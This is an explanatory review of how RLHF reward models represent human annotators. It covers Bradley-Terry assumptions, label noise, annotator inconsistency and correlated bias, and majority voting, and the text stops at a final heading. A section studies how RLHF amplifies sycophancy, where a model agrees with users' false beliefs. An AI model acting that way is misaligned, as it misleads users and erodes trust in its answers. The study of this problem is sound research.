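# Modeling human annotators when fine-tuning language models with human feedback

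## What a reward model assumes about the people who label its data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. The people who judge, called annotators, are often paid contractors. They usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To learn from those picks, developers need an annotator model, a rule that links what an annotator prefers to the label the annotator gives. Almost everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

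*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes a three-stage pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then collect preference pairs (a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred) and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. The annotators' choices affect the policy only through these scores. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

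### The formula

For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 predicts a 50% choice, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

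Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. It maximizes the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. If the reward model already gives the chosen response a lead of 2, that pair contributes log 0.88, or −0.13. If it gives the rejected response the lead, the pair contributes −2.13, and training pushes hard to change the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the labels can only teach the reward model about gaps.

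### What the formula takes for granted

The function $r$ takes only a prompt and a response, so the predicted chance of choosing one response over another is the same for every annotator. This is the homogeneity assumption, that one reward function describes all annotators. Developers pool the labels of many people into one likelihood, and the result, according to *PEBS* (2026), is a reward model that fits the average rater and no actual person. This average is taken over people's choices, which only partly reflect the strength of their preferences. For example, if half the annotators put response A 3 points ahead of response B and the other half put it 1 point behind, the mean gap is 1, which would mean A is chosen 73% of the time. But the two groups choose A 95% and 27% of the time, so A wins 61% of the labels and the reward model learns a gap of 0.45.

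The reward model also assumes that $r$ doesn't depend on when the annotator gives the label, so someone at the end of a long shift has the same scores in mind as in the morning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) instead lets the score depend on the annotator's state $s$, as $r(x, y \mid s)$. The labels then become an average over whatever states occurred during collection, and the reward model fits a mixture, by the same arithmetic as with the two groups above. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that the annotator has a preference about the pair and that the task captures it. Some labels report a stable preference, others report a weak one that the annotator forms in response to the question, and others report no preference, but all three kinds look the same in the dataset.

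The log-likelihood adds the log-probabilities of the labels, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities. This gives the probability of the whole dataset only if the labels are independent given the responses, so that an error in one label doesn't help predict an error in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the Bradley-Terry assumptions and describes it as "no annotator effects". An annotator who favors bullet points violates it, because one mistaken label from that person predicts the next. If thousands of annotators each label a little, such quirks mostly cancel, but the data hold less information than the number of labels suggests, sometimes much less. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 100 labels from one annotator whose errors correlate at 0.05 hold about as much information as 17 independent ones. If a handful of annotators label most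 of the data, or most annotators share the quirk, it affects the reward model's scores.

The last assumption concerns label noise, meaning random differences between the recorded labels and the preferences they should report. In the Bradley-Terry model, the amount of noise depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, with more noise when the scores are closer. If the gap is the same, a hard comparison of two proofs has the same error rate as an easy comparison of two greetings. The gaps must also add up, so if annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time.

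### Two kinds of inconsistency

Consistency is the degree to which one annotator judges the same or equivalent material the same way each time. The standard model does not require much consistency. If an annotator draws a fresh error at every comparison, the formula predicts that they will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time at a gap of 1 (0.73² + 0.27²) and 79% of the time at a gap of 2. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the model allows for noisy or inconsistent choices, especially when the gap is small. Annotators do contradict themselves, but that alone is not an argument against the model.

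Some inconsistency follows a pattern. An annotator may favor whichever response comes first, or grow harsher as the day goes on. Annotators may also go in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons: A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on clarity, and C beat A on brevity. More labels help with random inconsistency but not with cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

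The Bradley-Terry formula also doesn't specify where the randomness in labels comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from annotators who each add a personal bias to the true value of each response and always pick the larger total. The labels are random only because the developer doesn't know which annotator will label a given pair, and they follow the Bradley-Terry formula if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution. Sun, Shen and Ton add that placing the randomness in the comparison itself gives the same formula. An annotator shown the same pair twice would always repeat the label under the first account, but only 61% of the time under the second if the responses' values differed by 1. A dataset with one label per pair fits both accounts equally well.

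### Two simple alterations

A misclick is about as likely on an obvious pair as on a close one, but the standard formula doesn't account for this. At a gap of 5, it predicts an error rate of only 0.7%. Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017, before the method spread to chatbots, when contractors compared one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people err at some constant rate that does not fall to zero however large the gap becomes. The prediction becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\text{gap}) + 0.05$, which never exceeds 95%. Since half of all random answers are correct by chance, this is equivalent to a 5% flip rate, the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the true one.

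The 10% allowance matters most for bad labels. If the reward model scores one response 5 points above another and the annotator picked the lower-scoring one, the standard loss on that pair is 5.0, and it keeps growing as the gap grows. With the allowance, the loss is 2.9 and can never exceed 3.0, so a few misclicks cannot bring the scores of two clearly unequal responses close together.

The other alteration gives each annotator $j$ a precision parameter $\beta_j$, which multiplies the gap:

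$$P_j(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

An annotator with a precision of 0 flips a coin, and one with a very high precision follows the scores almost without fail.

| Score gap | Standard formula | 10% random answers | Precision of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 92% |

Liu and colleagues find a single number per person too restrictive, since the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses a version in which the number can be negative, for annotators who systematically report the reverse of the shared ranking. In that version, reversing the signs of all the scores and all the annotators' numbers leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show which group of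 annotators is honest.

Neither alteration relaxes the homogeneity assumption, that all annotators share one ranking. A positive precision changes how reliably an annotator follows that ranking, but not the ranking itself. Estimating an annotator's precision directly also requires data that record who gave each label.

### Is the right order enough?

The formula can be defended even if it describes people badly, and Sun and colleagues make the best case. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, not predict how often people will choose one over another. Suppose a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same response, so the predicted probabilities can be quite wrong without changing the choice. Sun and colleagues replace the logistic curve with the weaker assumption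 that an annotator picks the truly better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in quality widens. They prove that, under this assumption, a reward model that agrees closely with the noisy labels also agrees, with high probability, with the true order.

The proof requires a reward model to match the labels "closely", which works out to more than 85% agreement. No reward model can agree with the labels more often than the labels agree with the truth. In the paper's worked examples, annotators label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, so no reward model could meet the condition in any of them. The informal argument does not depend on this condition. If the better response in every pair gets most of the labels, then with enough data the best prediction of the labels is the true order.

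But the defence still relies on the assumptions that matter most here. There must be one true order for everybody, and annotators must mostly get it right. A bias shared by most annotators would break the second assumption. The experiments included more than 12,000 runs, but they cannot settle whether people meet these assumptions, because existing reward models were used in place of human annotators.

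Ranking responses in the correct order is also not always enough. It suffices for picking the best of several samples, but the third stage of the pipeline usually trains the policy by policy gradient, in small steps toward higher-scoring responses, and the spacing of the scores affects those steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training slows down when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so dividing the variance by a thousand raises the bound tenfold. In a simplified setting, training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The paper's experiments, on models of up to 8 billion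 parameters, support the general point.

Annotators' random errors shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores. If annotators choose at random half the time on some topic, a true gap of 2 between two responses shows up in the labels as a gap of 0.8. Developers commonly rescale the scores, but this corrects the shrinkage only if it is the same for every prompt.

### The ICML workshops

*Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* was a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna on 26 July 2024. Its organizers thought researchers had paid little attention to these modeling choices, and objected that current approaches rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. The workshop page gives as examples the assumptions that people act rationally, that their feedback is unbiased, and that they all hold similar opinions (ICML, 2024).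 The organizers' criticism covered robots and recommender systems as well as chatbots. RLHF is one of nine items in the call for papers, with the fine-tuning of language models as its example (ICML, 2024). The call for the second workshop, in 2025, added feedback from AI systems to the list (ICML, 2025).

### Where human comparisons still enter training

Leading laboratories still collect human comparisons. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in the post-training dataset and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. Google (2026) also lists human-preference data in a July training-content summary.

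OpenAI is vaguer. For GPT-5.6, it mentions data from users, human trainers and researchers. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers conversations on ChatGPT, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data, without stating whether any of it consists of comparisons. Some of it may, since Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, shows a ChatGPT screen that offers the user two responses side by side. Lambert also points out that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders cannot check how the data shape the model.

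Much of the fine-tuning for mathematics and programming now uses verifiable rewards instead of human preferences. A program checks the answer or runs the code and returns a reward of 1 or 0, so no annotator model is necessary. Liu and colleagues regard these rewards as a complement to RLHF, since no program can check tone or helpfulness. Lambert likewise reserves preferences for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better.

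AI feedback replaces the annotator on some of those questions. In Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticizes and revises its own responses according to written principles, and an AI evaluator picks the better of two responses. Anthropic still describes the aim of post-training as behavior that fits the values in a written constitution, though it also still uses crowd workers. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at far lower cost, and that many systems retain some human supervision as an anchor. Developers generally use the same Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to an AI evaluator's choices. Using a single evaluator makes it much easier to meet the assumption that one score fits everyone, but the independence assumption becomes harder to meet because any bias the evaluator has can recur in every label it produces.

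## Whether annotators are consistent and independent

### Asking the same person twice

In most preference datasets, no annotator judges the same pair twice, so there is little direct evidence on consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants to compare responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one response drew on personal details and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

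These rates alone cannot refute the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators pick the favored response with 80% probability on every pair, which corresponds to an ordinary score gap of about 1.4, the model predicts that two choices match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The same 68% would appear if annotators had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. The rates do count against the account based only on fixed private biases, under which annotators would never reverse a choice.

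Ten people are a small sample. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be due to chance. The scale also offered "about the same", so some participants may have moved to the middle without reversing their choice. The researchers still thought the weaker judgments were too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they kept only 291 clear preferences out of 673.

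Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked strength labels on a much larger scale, but by comparing different people rather than asking the same people again. They used HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset in which several annotators judge each pair of responses and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They set one annotator's vote aside, kept the case only if all the others agreed on the better response, and checked whether the vote they had set aside matched. It matched 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when the average was above 1.5.

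Stronger judgments are therefore easier to reproduce, but the standard formula uses only the direction of each choice, not its strength. The agreement rates are also suspiciously high. If three annotators each picked the better response with 80% probability, one annotator's vote would match the other two, when those two agreed, only 76% of the time. A filter that removed votes more than two points apart on the scale would guarantee the 100% agreement above 1.5, so that figure may reflect data cleaning more than human judgment.

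### Labels without a preference behind them

The standard model can account for random inconsistency as long as the annotator has an underlying preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often don't have one. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

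The researchers also looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's rate of inconsistency was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

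The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The paper also reports 54.9% for a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response both times, and an annotator can reasonably rate two different responses differently, even if the prompts match.

For a stricter test, the researchers narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The ratings still differed by 35 points on average. They sorted these cases into four types:

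| Type of response | Cases | Example from one annotator | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
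| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a claim about leaders of insurrections, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

These percentages apply only to the 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all human feedback is empty. Sorting the cases also required judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to decide whether a preference was plausible. Inconsistent ratings also don't always mean inconsistent comparisons, since an annotator who feels generous one day may rate both responses 20 points higher and still choose the same one.

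### When the wording changes the answer

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings within the three pairs of prompts they found that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers also compared four pairs in which they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and seven pairs cannot represent harmful requests in general.

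The averages from this test matter more for a reward model than the extreme cases. When two questions about reverse-engineering an app were worded differently, 22% of annotators gave them very different ratings, but the mean ratings were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) because the differences went in both directions and canceled out. The two reactor prompts had means of 79.6 and 64.7. Their wording shifted many annotators' ratings in the same direction, so averaging over more annotators would not remove the difference.

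### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. If this is right, inconsistency makes a dataset more permissive and also adds noise to the labels.

For this result, the researchers measured inconsistency using ratings of different prompts, not repeated questions. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A high ratio may mean that an annotator has no stable view, or that they distinguish an innocent privacy question from a dangerous one where a stricter colleague rates both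 near 100. The link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come partly from the measure itself.

To see whether this affects the final labels, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. Filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Some flips were inevitable, since the two halves differ by 13 points and many prompts lie near the threshold. The choice of annotators can therefore change safety labels, but this does not show that the filtered labels are better. The researchers did not test whether training a reward model on the filtered data would help.

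### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation for these findings is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This rules out annotators who click at random throughout, but not those who concentrate on hard questions and rush through greetings, where most of the non-attitudes appeared. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that we cannot tell from ratings what an annotator was thinking. The cause matters in practice because better pay or shorter shifts might reduce inattention, but would not help if annotators have no opinion about a greeting.

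Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for uneven noise. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) estimates item quality and rater reliability together. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats each annotator's precision parameter as a measure of commitment. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could account for much of the inconsistency, but argue that the four types of response need different treatments, which a single noise scale cannot provide, and that symmetric noise cannot explain why ratings lean permissive.

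For non-attitudes, the objection to their argument seems stronger than they allow. Someone with no preference between two greetings will choose each about half the time, and a score gap of 0 describes this well. The labels waste money but do little harm. Wording effects are harder to account for because they can push many people in the same direction. A reliability score for each person would also miss much of the problem, because in the paper's statistical model of PluriHarms, differences between themes account for about half of the variance in inconsistency and differences between annotators for about a tenth. Demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of the inconsistency.

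Developers could learn more by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, which would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to catch someone who answers easy items at random, but for an annotator whose true consistency rate is 68%, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Repeating questions would give a much better estimate for the whole workforce and help separate noise from persistent disagreement.

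### Four thousand labels, or 672

Independence can fail even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose 40 annotators give 100 labels each, and the errors within each person's labels correlate at 0.05. For estimating an average, such as how often annotators choose the longer response, the effective number of labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{4000}{1+99\times 0.05} \approx 672$$

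where $N$ is the total number of labels, $m$ the number per annotator and $\rho$ the correlation. Asking the same 40 people for more labels would barely help, because at this correlation one person can never supply more information than 20 independent labels. The ceiling for the group is 800. Spreading the original 4,000 labels over 400 annotators would raise the effective number to about 2,760.

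This loss applies to general habits, such as a taste for length or bullet points. It matters less for the gap between two particular responses that each annotator judges once. Annotators can also resemble each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers 1,000 workers in groups of 200, each group sharing a vendor and working conditions. It calculates that, with one label per worker and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 1,000 labels hold about as much information as 48 independent labels. Nobody has directly measured these correlations among RLHF annotators, so 0.05 and 0.1 are only illustrations.

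### Biases that more labels do not remove

Recruiting more independent annotators can restore the precision lost to correlation, but it doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, which shifts the average itself. Suppose 20% of labels come from people whose circumstances make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, the average shifts by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 where there should be none. With 672 effective labels, the standard error is about 2 points, so the shift is hard to see. Collecting 100 times as many would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points but leave the 3-point shift unchanged.

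Checking labels with additional reviewers can increase confidence in wrong labels if the reviewers share the annotator's biases. Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of incorrect ones. If reviewers err independently, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 4, and three approvals multiply them by 64. But if they all share the original annotator's preference for long responses, they may approve the annotator's incorrect label as readily as a correct one, and their approvals then provide no evidence. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods which treat such reviews as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Its alternative estimates the probability of a shared bias jointly with the probability that the label is correct, and can request a new label when another review would be uninformative. In simulations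 where shared bias made reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined loss from errors and reviewing by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating the two probabilities separately. The gain is modest, and the kinds of bias to look for must be specified in advance.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is the best-studied example of a bias that may come from annotators. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from the labels to the policy. For prompts in which the user states a false belief, they pair a response that agrees with one that corrects the user, and take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in each pair. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and these log-odds are positive on average, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher mean score. Their proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting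 more labels from the same population would not help.

The policy can then favor agreement much more strongly than the annotators did. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, which makes its reward 0.41 higher. If the penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a weight of 0.2, full optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41/0.2}$, or about 7.6. A policy that initially agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time would end up doing so 65% of the time.

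A reward model can favor correction on average even when most labels favor agreement, because the log-odds give great weight to lopsided choices. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in each of nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, most labels favor agreement, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model would favor correction on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions, using 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. This confirms that the difference in average scores predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls, but it doesn't establish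 that annotators caused the difference, since a reward model may also score a false answer higher because it can't identify the true one. The evidence about people comes from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that annotators tend to prefer responses matching the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness.

The paper also conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since that person shares the misconception. ChatGPT users are in this position when they choose between two replies to their own question. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture.

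### Allowing for what annotators know

Annotators may also reward a false answer because they cannot tell that it is false. Under the standard model, this would look like evidence that they care little about truth. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 ICML workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their real values. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did.

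Suppose annotators choose a true answer over a fluent false one 55% of the time. The standard formula then gives the true answer a reward only 0.2 higher. If annotators can recognize the true answer in 30% of the pairs and guess in the rest, they must choose it 67% of the time when they recognize it, which implies a difference of 0.7. If they can recognize it in only 15% of the pairs, the difference is 1.6. The labels are the same in every case, so the developer has to estimate the recognition rate from other data, such as a quiz or questions with known answers. A wrong estimate would put a new bias into the reward model.

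*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the idea to evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did during a complex task. It analyzes when modeling their beliefs is enough to recover their values and when ambiguity remains. Because an exact model of someone's beliefs is rarely available, the paper proposes a weaker requirement and suggests using the internal representations of AI models to meet it. It describes this proposal as preliminary.

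### Annotators under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that working conditions could also give annotators a shared bias. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained distress come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If many of them handle disturbing material for the same vendor, the preference could spread through the dataset. The paper offers no direct evidence that this has happened. The strain it cites is documented mainly among content moderators, and whether it affects people who compare chatbot responses is an open question.

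The hypothesis is at least testable. If it is true, an annotator's preference for validation should grow with exposure to distressing content, and the effect on models should be concentrated in conversations about crisis or loneliness. Label patterns that stay stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions would count against it. Testing the first prediction requires records of individual annotators that only companies and their vendors hold.

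### Annotators who ask a chatbot

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that workers were increasingly passing their tasks to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. OpenAI has thousands of contractors, and the number of dismissals is weak evidence of how many others do the same without being caught.

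Surveys suggest that how often crowdworkers use language models depends greatly on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk as using language models. The samples were small, and answering a survey is different from comparing responses, so these percentages are not estimates for RLHF. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

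A hundred annotators who consult the same chatbot give close to one independent opinion, and that opinion may differ from their own in a consistent direction. In the memory study, a language model asked to judge the pairs matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Automatic evaluators also chose the personalized response substantially more often than the users did. Repeating questions may not reveal that an annotator is relying on a chatbot, because a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time would make the annotator look unusually consistent.

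## Whether disagreement between annotators is label noise

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, developers usually keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote give the reward model the same training label. This makes sense if disagreement is label noise. If five annotators err independently and each picks the better response 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, and a larger panel would be right more often.

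Now suppose that people have firm preferences, with 60% preferring response A and 40% preferring response B. The majority of a random panel of five would pick A 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 would pick it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on every individual label would score A 0.4 higher than B. Trained on majority labels, it would score A 0.8 higher with panels of five and 3.9 higher with panels of 101. Larger panels would help if the disagreement came from random errors, but here they remove almost all evidence of the minority's preference from the labels.

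In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on either majority labels or the share of annotators who chose each response. On MultiPref, a public dataset with four annotators per pair, training on majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better response (75.9% against 71.7%), but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of ordinary human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). On HelpSteer3, training on vote shares gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks. So majority labels don't always reduce accuracy, and whether they do plausibly depends on why annotators disagree.

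### Why annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two datasets to study why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, 189 annotators compared about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a pair a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and three to five people scored each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

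A pair was counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

These shares don't rule out noise. Four annotators who each picked the better response 80% of the time would split on 59% of pairs, although ties and slight preferences make the comparison inexact. The researchers therefore read contested pairs to look for possible causes of disagreement. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs per dataset, and then three researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

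| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Advice on gold or silver necklaces in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
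| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Rejecting or listing ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A mild or a blunt correction of a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
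| Errors in a response | A false answer to a question in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or mind less than others, contributed to 14% and 24% of disagreements in the two datasets studied. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

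The percentages are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. The ten causes do not include misclicks, hurried reading or random choice, so the researchers had no category for a disagreement that was pure noise. If one response has 356 words and the other 53, annotators could plausibly disagree because their tastes differ, but an annotator with no view on length might have chosen at random. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of just under 0.6 on each dataset.

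The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups of annotators. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Random error alone could produce that much disagreement. If all four annotators had the same preferences and each picked the better response 80% of the time, the figure would be about 11%, leaving ties aside.

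### Reward models on contested pairs

A reward model that reflected disagreement would give similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model, and measured the probability each model gave to the response it favored. On MultiPref, training with majority labels produced an average of 0.79 for pairs on which annotators agreed and 0.80 for contested pairs. Training on every individual label lowered both averages, to 0.67 for agreed pairs and a similar value for contested pairs.

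The reward models were less decisive when most annotators called the pair a tie (0.66 with majority labels), so they could partly detect ties but not disagreement between annotators. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this failure, since it allows equal scores for very different responses. Perhaps contested responses differ in conspicuous ways, such as length, and the reward model scores them by the average annotator's taste. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's scores instead of choices did a little better, with an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on contested ones.

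Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness with a different test. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. An existing reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and required a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the votes were more lopsided. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63. The test is small, and it relies on three people's estimates of public opinion.

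### Giving each response a mean and a variance

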